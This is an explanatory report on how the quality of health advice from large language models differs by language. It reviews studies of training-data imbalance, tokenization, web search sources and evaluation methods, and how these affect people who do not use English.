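# Language disparities in medical advice from large language models, and whether they are unfair to people who do not use English

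## Language models as a source of health advice for non-English speakers

A large language model, or model for short, is a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. Many people now ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, about symptoms, medicines and test results. The same question can get a better or worse answer depending on the language it is asked in. This difference in quality is called a language gap. The gap has become small for the strongest models in widely used languages, but it remains large for many other models in languages such as Swahili and Zulu.

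*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 150 health questions in English and Chinese, including whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. In an invented example, two women with a burning pain ask that question, one in each language. Both are told the same thing about cranberries, but only the English answer adds that fever or back pain means seeing a doctor the same day.

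The second woman may have been wronged, because she had the same need and used the same product but got less from it. She has no way of knowing this, because she never sees the English answer. On the other hand, nobody decided to give her less, and without the chatbot she might have had no answer at all. The difference may not be unfair if the Chinese answer differs because it sends her to a kind of clinic that exists where she lives. Judging whether she was treated unfairly requires some knowledge of how models produce answers and of what care is like for people who do not share a language with their doctor.

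### How a model is trained and how it answers

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The lower the probability it gave the token that actually came next, the larger the penalty, and after each large batch of predictions the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. After trillions of predictions, the model continues text very well, and its internal numbers reflect much of the text's medical content. In the second stage, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds helpfully to questions.

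To produce an answer, the model repeatedly computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token and adds it to the text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question in the same language can get different answers. Some chatbots first run a web search and add the pages they find to the text the model works from.

A language model uses the same internal numbers to process every language, so a fact that appears only in English text can still turn up in a Swahili answer. This transfer is unreliable, though, and a model trained on little Swahili text may also misinterpret the question or phrase the answer badly. Most training text is in a few languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that English sources supplied over 92% of the training text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

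### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and labelled data for training and testing models, and a low-resource language has little. Labelled data means examples that someone has marked with the right answer, such as a question paired with its correct reply. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, turned this distinction into a six-level scale. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) restates the scale and supplies some of the examples below.

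| Level | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo, Nepali | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Bengali, Urdu | 28 | 1.1 billion |
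| 4 | Much text, a fair amount of labelled data | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean, Hindi | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Dominant online, heavy investment | English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of speakers does not determine a language's resource level. Joshi and colleagues compare two unnamed official languages. One had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other had 18 million native speakers and only 5,500 articles.

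The scale dates from 2020, and Wikipedia is a narrow measure. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) places most African languages in levels 0 to 2 and argues for revising the levels based on the amount of text in Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web that is closer to what models train on. Researchers also have no agreed line between "high-resource" and "low-resource" languages. Yang and colleagues count Indonesian as high-resource but Bengali and Urdu as low-resource, although all three are at level 3 in the table. A finding about "low-resource languages" therefore depends a good deal on which languages the researchers include.

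### Advice, decision support and translation

Discussions of AI and language in medicine often group together uses with quite different risks. When a member of the public asks a chatbot for advice, nobody checks the answer before they act on it. They describe the problem in everyday words and may leave out details a nurse would ask about.

In decision support, a clinician types in a case and asks the model for possible diagnoses or a drug dose. The clinician has the training to reject a bad suggestion. In many countries clinicians also write their notes in English whatever language the patient speaks, so a model's weakness in that language may not affect these suggestions.

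Using a model to translate a hospital's leaflets or discharge instructions is different from asking it for advice, because hospital staff have already written the medical content and a bilingual reader can check the translation against the original line by line. Public Health Post's *When AI Translations Fall Short* describes a test by Melissa Martos and colleagues, who had an AI tool translate discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. Professional interpreters rated the translations for fluency, accuracy, meaning and the likely effect of errors on care. Human translations scored better in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, but there was no notable difference in Spanish. A lot of digital text exists in Chinese, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, and Martos and colleagues suspect that sentence structure also matters. The test did not measure how well the same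 tool would answer a parent's question in Somali.

*Designing Beyond Language* (2025) reports interviews about AI for Spanish speakers with limited English. The 14 interviewees were patient navigators, who help patients find their way through the health system. They thought AI could help with education and language support, but worried about cultural misunderstandings, misinformation, privacy and patients' unstable access to technology. Some feared it would replace the human company that navigators give. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but several of the concerns are not about the accuracy of the model's medical information.

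### What language barriers do to care without AI

In the United States, "limited English proficiency" means a limited ability to speak, read, write or understand English. According to a 2024 letter on federal health rules, HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), someone may speak English well enough for one purpose and still be unable to read it for another, and health care uses technical vocabulary. For example, a man who works in English may still need the instructions for his heart medicine in Vietnamese.

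About 27.6 million people in the United States, or 8.7% of those over the age of five, have limited English proficiency, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Census figures for 2025 in USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* imply a similar number, about 27.4 million. *Language Barriers in Health Care* (Gonzalez-Barrera, Hamel and colleagues, 2024), published by the health research organisation KFF, reports that 62% of adults with limited English proficiency speak Spanish, 7% Chinese and 3% Vietnamese. Because most of this group speaks one of the languages with the most text for training models, American evidence may overstate how well models serve the rest of the world.

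People who expect not to be understood may put off seeing a doctor or skip preventive visits. Those who do go may be unable to describe their symptoms, which can lead to a wrong diagnosis, or may leave with instructions they cannot read. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights cites a 2020 study by Alisa Khan and colleagues in which hospitalised children were twice as likely to be harmed by their medical care if their parents had limited English. It also cites KFF's survey, in which 30% of adults with limited English who had recently used health care had trouble understanding a provider's instructions, and 27% had trouble filling a prescription or understanding how to use it.

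The effect of language is hard to separate from that of money. In the same survey, 33% of adults with limited English had no health insurance, against 7% of those proficient in English, and the Commission accepts that such differences probably explain part of the gap in health. Studies that compare people within one language group come closer to isolating the effect of language. *Patient–physician language concordance and long-term mortality* (Reaume, Holahan and colleagues, 2026) followed 50,375 Canadians who had answered a national health survey between 2003 and 2014, and recorded deaths up to the end of 2017. Among people who mainly spoke a language other than English or French at home, those who spoke that language with their regular doctor died at a rate 27% lower than those who did not (a hazard ratio of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.83). For French speakers outside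 Quebec, the rate was 11% lower, but the confidence interval extended to no difference.

Nearly nine in ten people in the first of those groups could speak English or French, so the association is not confined to patients who could not talk to a doctor in either language. It may not be causal, however. The researchers adjusted for income, education, existing illness and social factors, but people who find a doctor in their own language may differ in ways a survey does not record, such as having relatives nearby who help. *Patient-Physician Language Concordance and Cardiovascular Outcomes Among Patients With Hypertension* found a similar pattern among patients with high blood pressure who spoke neither official language at home: a shared language was associated with a 40% lower rate of cardiovascular death, but with no difference in hospital stays for stroke. Together, the Canadian results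 make it likely that understanding one's doctor has some effect on survival, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The results also concern doctors, who examine patients and know their history, so a chatbot would not bring the same benefit just by being fluent in a patient's language.

Human help is also unevenly available. A fact sheet from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights cites a study in which about a quarter of hospitals in areas with large populations of limited-English speakers offered no language assistance. Most community organisations the Commission surveyed thought Spanish speakers were served well, while speakers of less common languages struggled to get interpreters. Models often have the least training data in those same languages. Reaume and colleagues found that only 1.8% of people in Canada who mainly spoke an Indigenous language used it with their regular doctor.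 Their sample included just 1,970 such speakers, too few to test whether sharing a language with their doctor was associated with longer survival.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in June 2026 said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% because they cost little or nothing, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) put use over the past year at 32%. A late 2025 poll published by West Health (2026) with Gallup put the figure at one in four adults, or over 66 million people. The polls used different questions, so the three figures do not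 show a rise over time.

There is much less data on use by language. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 39% of Hispanic adults and 56% of Asian adults used chatbots for health, compared with 29% of white adults, but ethnicity is a poor stand-in for language, and their Asian sample represents only English speakers. KFF interviewed 1,343 people, 75 of them in Spanish, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. With 75 people, chance can move a percentage by about 11 points in either direction. Use by language is also hard to infer from other patterns, because Hispanic adults use chatbots for health more than white adults do, people with lower incomes and less schooling use them less, and many people with limited English belong to both groups.

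*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* asked people which languages they used with ChatGPT for any purpose, not only health. Of the 230 ChatGPT users in its online sample, 93.5% used English, 7.4% Spanish, and 4.8% each German and Polish. *But it sounded confident* surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and 45% had asked a chatbot for medical advice. Both samples are small, and the European survey was offered in English and German. Neither survey shows how many people ask chatbots health questions in Swahili, Zulu or Bengali. Poor answers are more likely in these languages, and their speakers may have no doctor to correct a mistake. Yang and colleagues note that nearly half the world's population lacks access to essential health services.

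### What makes a health answer good

Researchers most often test accuracy, which is whether an answer's statements are true. For the cranberry question, Wu and colleagues marked each answer as correct or incorrect. They scored three other qualities from 1 to 10. Comprehensiveness, or completeness, is whether the answer gives the explanation and caveats a reader needs. Understandability, which is close to what others call readability, is whether a person without medical training can follow the answer. Precision is lower when an answer contains padding, digressions or invented material.

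Actionability and safety also matter to someone deciding what to do tonight. Actionability is how clearly the answer tells the reader what to do next, including which symptoms to watch for, how long to wait, and whom to call. Safety is whether a person who follows the answer, or misunderstands it in a predictable way, could come to harm. An answer can do well on one quality and badly on another. The Chinese answer in the invented case was accurate and easy to read, but it was incomplete, gave no next step, and was unsafe for a woman whose infection had reached her kidneys.

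## How unequal online health information shapes the answers

Health text on the web shapes a chatbot's answers through training and, in some products, through web search. A Turkish or Amharic speaker can get a worse answer because the text does not exist in their language, developers left it out of training, the model fails to use in one language what it learned in another, or the search returns the wrong pages.

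### How much health text exists in each language

Estimates of the English share of the web range from a fifth to a half, depending on what researchers count. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* counts pages instead of sites and estimates about 20% for English and 19% for Chinese.

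Each language's share of Common Crawl, the public copy of the web mentioned earlier, is more relevant to training. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skills from the translation company RWS, lists English at 41%, German at 6%, Czech at 1.15%, Arabic at 0.65% and Nepali at 0.053%. Some of the imbalance comes from how the data is collected, and the organisation behind Common Crawl has acknowledged that its data has always leaned towards English.

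These figures cover all text, and health text may be even more lopsided. Mohit Chandra, who co-led an early study of chatbots' health answers in four languages, pointed out in Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* that most medical education is in English, even in countries where most people speak another language. Many doctors who could write health pages in Hindi therefore learned the material in English.

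Quality is a problem as well as quantity. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), web text in low- and medium-resource languages is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all, and it comes from a narrower range of sources. Nigatu, Canny and Chasins (2024) found that Wikipedia has less content, and of lower quality, in the languages of African communities. Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Void*, studied health searches in Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. They describe "data voids", areas online with little or no reliable information, which they say people increasingly encounter on social media because they use it as a search engine.

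An English page does not always make up for the lack of one in a person's first language, even if they can read English. *Scope of Online Maternal Health Information in Kinyarwanda* (2025) examines how much pregnancy advice exists online in the language that over 99% of Rwandans speak. It cites earlier research in which people who preferred to read about health in their first language used second-language sources less, however well they knew the second language.

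### What enters the training data

The 92% English share of GPT-3's training data dates from 2020, and recent technical reports rarely give such figures. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them from the models' output. They had each model generate 100,000 passages, prompted only with the marker that starts a text, and ran language-identification software on the results. This method assumes that a model's output resembles its training data.

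| Text | English | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | All languages outside the web's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 7.5% |

Meta did publish the shares for an older model, Llama 2, and the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the real one (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect). This is better evidence for the order of the languages than for the exact percentages. Takase and Honda used small versions of openly available models, so the figures may not hold for the strongest commercial chatbots.

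Even so, the training text appears to be far more English than the web it came from. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl, but it makes up less than 1.5% of the estimated training text for all three models. Russian text is not scarce online, so developers must have selected or filtered text in ways that favoured English (and Chinese, in Alibaba's case). Arabic, Swahili and Bengali, which all fall in the last column, are affected by this selection and also have little text online to begin with.

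A small share can still be a lot of text. Takase and Honda estimate that the Japanese text in Llama 3.1's training data, 1.8% of the total, came to about 274 billion tokens.

### Health articles in five Wikipedias

Wikipedia allows a direct comparison between the health information available in a language and the answers models give in it, because models train on Wikipedia and many of its articles exist in several languages. Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A*, made this comparison for English, German, Turkish, Chinese and Italian, using their own dataset, MultiWikiHealthCare. They collected health topics that had trended on Google since 2004 and found the matching Wikipedia articles. A tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then split each article into single facts and searched for a match for each fact in the other language. The table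 covers 502 articles.

| Edition | Paragraphs | Facts | English facts also found in this edition | This edition's facts also found in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,752 | 205,468 | – | – |
| German | 18,284 | 118,268 | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| Italian | 14,846 | 96,342 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| Turkish | 8,554 | 47,711 | 33.8% | 91.8% |
| Chinese | 728 | 6,155 | 7.0% | 59.5% |

The average English article contained about 409 facts, the German one 236 and the Turkish one 95. The Chinese figures are doubtful because they amount to fewer than two paragraphs per article, so the software may well have missed text.

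The tool's matching of facts is also rough. Native speakers checked 50 facts per language, and their judgements agreed with the tool's fairly well for Turkish (a score of 0.84, where guessing would get 0.57) but not much better than chance for Italian (0.64 against 0.54). The exact overlap between two editions is therefore uncertain, though the finding that English articles contain much more is reliable. The editions also differ in what they cite. All of them cite American health agencies, but German articles also cite German sources such as the country's public health institute.

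To see which Wikipedia edition the models' answers resembled, Schlicht and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write questions based on facts that appeared in both languages, then translated the questions into English with Google Translate. After quality checks, they had between 502 and 997 questions per language. Three openly available models, Llama 3.3, Qwen3-Next and Aya Expanse, answered both versions. The researchers then translated all the text into English and used a scoring program to rate how well the matching passage from each Wikipedia edition supported each answer.

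The answers were closer to English Wikipedia in every comparison, even when the question was in another language. For questions in Turkish, Llama's answers scored 30.9 against the English passages and 27.4 against the Turkish ones. For Chinese, the scores were 28.1 and 22.4, and for German they were almost equal, at 18.6 and 18.1. All the scores are low because chatbot answers contain much that a short passage does not. When the same Turkish questions were asked in English, the scores fell against both the Turkish passages (to 17.0) and the English ones (to 21.6), so changing the language did more than switch the model from one source to another.

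These numbers probably overstate the preference for English somewhat, because where a question had several matching English passages, the researchers kept the highest score. Following the English article also does not always make an answer worse. For a question in the dataset about when low blood sugar usually occurs, the Turkish passage is about seriously ill people in hospital, but the model's Turkish answer opened with diabetes treatment, as its English answer did. Hearing about diabetes first is probably more useful to most people who ask that question.

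In a last experiment, the researchers asked the questions in English and added the relevant passage from the local-language Wikipedia, translated into English. Llama's match with the German passages rose from 16.9 to 80.7, and with the Turkish ones from 17.3 to 78.7. Aya's rose much less, to 34.7 and 41.5. The researchers also tried giving the models ten articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, found by searching for the topic and a nationality. This brought the answers closer to English Wikipedia than to the local edition, and some answers became tentative because many of the articles were irrelevant.

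Unsurprisingly, a model given the right passage largely repeats it. The PubMed result suggests that finding the passage is harder. Nobody checked the passages or the answers for medical accuracy, so an answer with a higher score is closer to Wikipedia but not necessarily better.

### How knowledge passes between languages inside a model

Interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a model, helps explain why a question in Turkish gets an answer that resembles an English article. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recomputes at every layer. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar numbers whatever language they are in, and in models that learned mostly from English, those numbers are close to the ones for English text. If the numbers for an Arabic question about insulin are close enough to those for the same question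 in English, the model can use what it learned from English pages to answer it. If they are too far apart, the model may fail to answer correctly, even though it would do so in English.

*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), from New York University Abu Dhabi and Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, looked for such failures in Mistral-Small-3.2, an openly available model. The model answered 57.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly in English and 50.8% in Arabic. In Arabic, it missed 29.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in English.

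The researchers first estimated how probable the right answer was at each layer of the model. In the Arabic runs, this probability rose to about the English level by the middle of the network, then fell before the output. On questions the model got wrong in both languages, it never rose. Next they reran the Arabic questions, replacing the numbers at a single layer with those from the English run. At layer 24 this closed more than 80% of the gap between the languages, while at earlier layers it had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the model has the medical knowledge but fails to express it in Arabic.

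This is probably true of some of the questions, but not of all 29.6%. The paper's totals imply that the model got about 17% of all questions right only in English, and about 10% right only in Arabic. The model is unlikely to know that much medicine only in Arabic. Many of the differences in both directions are more likely to come from near-guesses that changed with the wording, or from errors in the machine translation that produced the English questions.

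The replacement experiment is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the English run may already have produced the answer by layer 24. If so, the swap just copies that answer into the Arabic run. The layer-by-layer estimates are better evidence that the answer was present in the Arabic run. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* does cite earlier work outside medicine in which the same kind of replacement corrected most failed answers, and in which factual recall suffered more than abstract reasoning.

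A model may reason better in a language other than English. Takase and Honda gave models school mathematics problems in eleven languages and had them reason in English, Chinese or Japanese. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 did best when reasoning in English. LLM-jp, a Japanese model whose training text is an estimated 36% Japanese, did best when reasoning in Japanese, getting 49% of answers correct compared with 44% in English.

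Some knowledge is unlikely to transfer between languages because it exists mainly in one. Takase and Honda compared models on Japanese tests and found that scores in mathematics and general subjects rose with the total amount of training in any language, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese text. They did not test medicine, but a similar pattern seems likely there. A model can learn how insulin works from English pages, but it is much less likely to learn from them what a pharmacy in Dhaka calls a particular brand of insulin, or which number to call for an ambulance in Nairobi.

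### Tokenization and the Arabic exam questions

Another possible cause is tokenization, which splits text into tokens, the units a model processes. Before training a model, developers fix its list of possible tokens, usually by choosing the most common sequences of characters in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words get their own tokens and words in other languages are split into pieces. For example, although the splits vary between models, "diabetes" might be a single token, while its Arabic equivalent, السكري (al-sukkari), might become four: ال, which means "the", followed by س, كر and ي. Arabic also attaches words such as "and" and "for" to the front of a noun, so one medical term appears in many forms, most too rare to get their own token.

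*How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) reports that the Arabic word for "hello" takes five tokens, while the English word takes one. In a small test with ten parallel sentences, *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed 1.62 times as many tokens in Arabic as in English, and the older Mistral-7B needed 3.94 times as many. More tokens make a question more expensive to process and use up more of the limited text a model can take in at once.

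In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined, among other things, whether this also makes the answers worse. They tested six openly available models on 4,989 multiple-choice questions from Arabic medical exams and on English machine translations of the same questions. English words took about 1.5 to 1.6 tokens each.

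| Model | Tokens per Arabic word | Correct in Arabic | Correct in English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.39 | 62.4% | 62.9% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2.06 | 50.3% | 57.8% | 7.5 |
| Meditron 3 70B | 2.45 | 50.5% | 58.8% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.42 | 42.1% | 57.6% | 15.5 |
| Med42-70B | 2.42 | 33.6% | 53.2% | 19.6 |

The sixth model, Google's MedGemma, had a gap of 3.1 points. Tokenization cannot explain the differences between these models. Meditron, Llama and Med42 split Arabic words into almost exactly the same number of pieces, but their gaps range from 8 to 20 points. DeepSeek splits them into nearly as many pieces but has hardly any gap. Meditron and Med42 had gaps of at least 8 points despite extra medical training.

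Abouzahir and colleagues found that accuracy in Arabic fell as the questions got longer, while accuracy in English held up fairly well. This pattern is consistent with tokenization reducing accuracy in Arabic, but longer questions may be harder for other reasons, and the researchers describe their analysis as "diagnostic rather than causal". They also did not check the English translations by hand. Any faulty translations would have lowered the English scores, so the real gaps would be larger than those reported.

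They also asked the models how confident they were in each answer. Higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy in both languages, with a correlation of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English. This does more harm in Arabic because more of the answers are wrong. A patient who asks one of these models whether it is sure would have no reason to be reassured by a "yes". Asking for an explanation before the answer raised DeepSeek's Arabic score by about one point and lowered its English score by 17 points, possibly in part because the explanations had to fit within 70 tokens.

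Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, isolated the effect of the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces) by training small models that differed only in their tokenizer. They compared 54 tokenizers and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. The choice of tokenizer made a difference in every language, and a larger one in languages with less training text. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample made predictions worse in all of them. But the obvious fix, giving the smaller languages a bigger share of the sample, also made predictions in those languages worse.

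Tokenization therefore has a causal effect on how well a model predicts text. How much it affects medical answers is still unknown, because Meister and colleagues did not test any. They report that language accounts for 99.4% of the variation in scores, but a large part of the difference between languages comes from the unit of measurement. The score is calculated per byte of computer storage, and some scripts need more bytes per letter than others, so the figure does not mean that tokenizers explain only 0.6% of the language gap.

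### What chatbots find when they search the web

A chatbot that searches the web could in principle make up for gaps in its training. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) recorded the sources that the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview cited for mental health questions in June and July 2026. Native speakers translated three of the questions into Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. These questions were how doctors diagnose depression, where to get help with suicidal thoughts, and which sources of mental health information to trust. The team collected 30 answers per language from each product.

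English answers cited 12.3 sources on average and answers in other languages cited 9.2, but the products differed greatly. Perplexity cited about nine or ten in every language, while ChatGPT averaged 17.5 in English and 4.3 in Twi. A third of ChatGPT's Twi answers, 23% of its Japanese answers and 30% of Google's Hindi answers cited no sources. Japanese and Hindi both have plenty of web pages, so a shortage of sources is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the products sometimes did not search or did not show what they found.

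Nguyen and colleagues also checked where the links led. For Japanese and Spanish, 38% went to sites with a matching national address (such as .jp for Japan), compared with 3.3% for Nepali and Twi. Many other links went to pages in the right language on foreign or international sites. Including these raised the share of suitable links from 2.5% to 37.6% for Twi and from 11.3% to 46.2% for Spanish. The Spanish links often led to US government pages, such as the Spanish section of MedlinePlus, which may explain depression well to a reader in Lima but is a poor guide to Peruvian crisis services. The team identified each page's language from its web address and did not judge the quality of the pages or the answers.

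Even when a good local page exists, the search may miss it. *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025) explains that developers design search systems mainly for languages like English, and that these systems struggle with Amharic, whose words take many forms and whose script has over 230 syllable signs. Nigatu and colleagues note that a health search in Amharic or Tigrinya may return results in another language.

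### Whether scarce text causes the gap

Models tend to perform worse in languages with less online text. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. Quality rose closely with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86). But languages with little text also get less attention from developers. Burkert and colleagues put Korean and Arabic in their top group, ahead of Czech and Indonesian, which have more text, because every major developer works specifically on training and testing models in Korean and Arabic. The correlation cannot separate the effect of this work from the effect of the amount of text.

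For health articles alone, the correlation is much weaker. Schlicht and colleagues compared the length and richness of each Wikipedia article with the quality of the models' answers on the same subject, and found correlations between 0.01 and 0.34, with the highest for Chinese. Weak correlations are to be expected if models take most of their medical facts from English, because a thin Turkish article would have little effect when there is a full English one.

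Experiments that change the training text can show whether it affects a model's performance. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on different mixtures of languages. Models trained with both English and Russian as main languages made better predictions in most other languages than models trained with only one of them as the main language, and adding text in less common languages improved the results in English. Performance in a language therefore depends partly on text in other languages. However, the models were small, and the experiment did not vary the amount of health text in a language and then test medical answers, which would be necessary to establish whether unequal health text causes unequal answers.

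The strongest reason to doubt that scarce online text explains everything is that models differ so much on the same language. Abouzahir and colleagues cite public estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 had roughly similar amounts of training, but Llama's gap in Arabic was about 15 points larger. Both developers had the same Arabic web text available, but they differed in how they chose and balanced their training text and how they trained the model afterwards.

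Scores can also improve while a language's share shrinks. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, Takase and Honda's estimate of the combined share of languages outside the web's top ten fell from 1.9% to 1.0%, but the score on mathematics problems in Swahili rose from 57% to 74%. Gemma 3 did better in Swahili (84%) than in Japanese (76%), which has far more text.

A plausible explanation is that a model needs enough text in a language to understand a question and write a clear reply, but can learn most of its medical facts from other languages. The amount it needs seems to be falling, since Burkert and colleagues found that the penalty for low-resource languages shrank with successive releases. If this is right, the main problem in Arabic is that models don't fully use medical facts they have already learned, and better training can fix much of it without more Arabic medical text. For a language such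 as Dzongkha, spoken in Bhutan, which makes up about 0.0001% of Common Crawl, a lack of text probably remains the main obstacle. Yang and colleagues found marked gaps in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu in nearly all of the 56 models they tested, so most of those models had not had enough text in these languages either. More English text will not supply local facts, such as the opening hours of a clinic in Kigali, if nobody has put them online in any language.

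## How differences between languages are measured

To measure the language gap, researchers usually choose a set of health questions, translate them, collect a model's answers in each language, score each answer against a reference answer (the one treated as correct), and subtract one language's score from another's. A mistake at any step can look like a weakness in the model.

### An early test in four languages

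Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, ran one of the first large tests of this kind, called XLingEval. They took 2,070 English health questions, many from members of the public, that already had expert answers. They translated the questions into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, choosing the best of three translation tools for each language after people rated the tools on 150 questions. They tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then used in the free version of ChatGPT, and MedAlpaca, a smaller model with extra medical training.

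To measure correctness, GPT-3.5 answered every question, then compared its own answer with the expert's and chose one of four labels. The table combines the results from three sets of questions.

| GPT-3.5's answer compared with the expert's | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complete and appropriate | 89.7% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Less complete and appropriate | 5.7% | 11.4% | 11.7% | 28.3% |
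| Neither similar nor contradictory | 4.0% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Contradictory | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Contradictions were ten times as common in Hindi as in English (111 answers compared with 11), but most of the drop in Hindi came from answers that left out information.

Because GPT-3.5 was used to grade its own output, medical experts checked 103 of its labels in each language. They agreed with about 94% of the labels in English and 95% in Spanish, but only 78% in Chinese and 84% in Hindi. The team could find only two experts per batch for Chinese and one for Hindi, so the check was weakest in the two languages where GPT-3.5's labels seemed least accurate.

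To measure consistency, the researchers asked each question ten times and compared the ten answers. When they counted shared two-word phrases, Hindi scored as low as half the English score. When they compared meaning, Hindi scored only slightly lower (0.94 against 0.97 on one set of questions, where 1 means identical), so GPT-3.5's answers varied mostly in wording.

To test verifiability, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 a question paired with a right or wrong answer and asked whether the answer was correct. On the largest set of questions, it scored 0.85 in English and Spanish, 0.73 in Chinese and 0.65 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect. MedAlpaca did much worse outside English. It often replied in the wrong language or repeated the same words, according to the project page for the published version, *Better to Ask in English* (2024).

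Newer models replaced both of these long ago, so the scores are only of historical interest. But researchers still use the same basic design, which still has most of the same problems.

### Choosing the questions

Exam questions are easy to score because each has one correct option, but they differ from the questions patients write. *BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,804 health questions from public Facebook groups in Bangladesh, where many people type Bangla in Latin letters. General practitioners wrote the reference answers. The researchers also prepared versions of the questions in standard Bangla script and in English. They told every model to reply in English, so that only the language of the question varied.

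In the human ratings, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.8 out of 100 on the English questions, 70.3 on standard Bangla and 48.2 on Bangla in Latin letters, which is how many people type it. A test that used only standard Bangla would have found a gap of 3.5 points from English and missed the gap of 25.6 points for Bangla in Latin letters. Because the models answered in English, the study could not detect badly written Bangla answers.

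### Translating the questions

Most tests are written in English and then translated, so translation errors can affect only the versions in other languages. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied widely used non-medical tests that had been machine-translated into European languages. In one French item, "wrong" in a question about morality had become "faux", which means factually incorrect. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on items with translation errors, even after the researchers allowed for whether the model could answer the English version. The errors barely changed which models ranked highest.

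*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar comparison for medicine. It contains the same 1,000 items in English and eight other languages: 300 multiple-choice questions, 300 items that ask whether one medical statement follows from another, and 400 open questions. Two medical experts reviewed each machine translation and corrected it where necessary. They rated the translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness, and changed 4.8% of the words.

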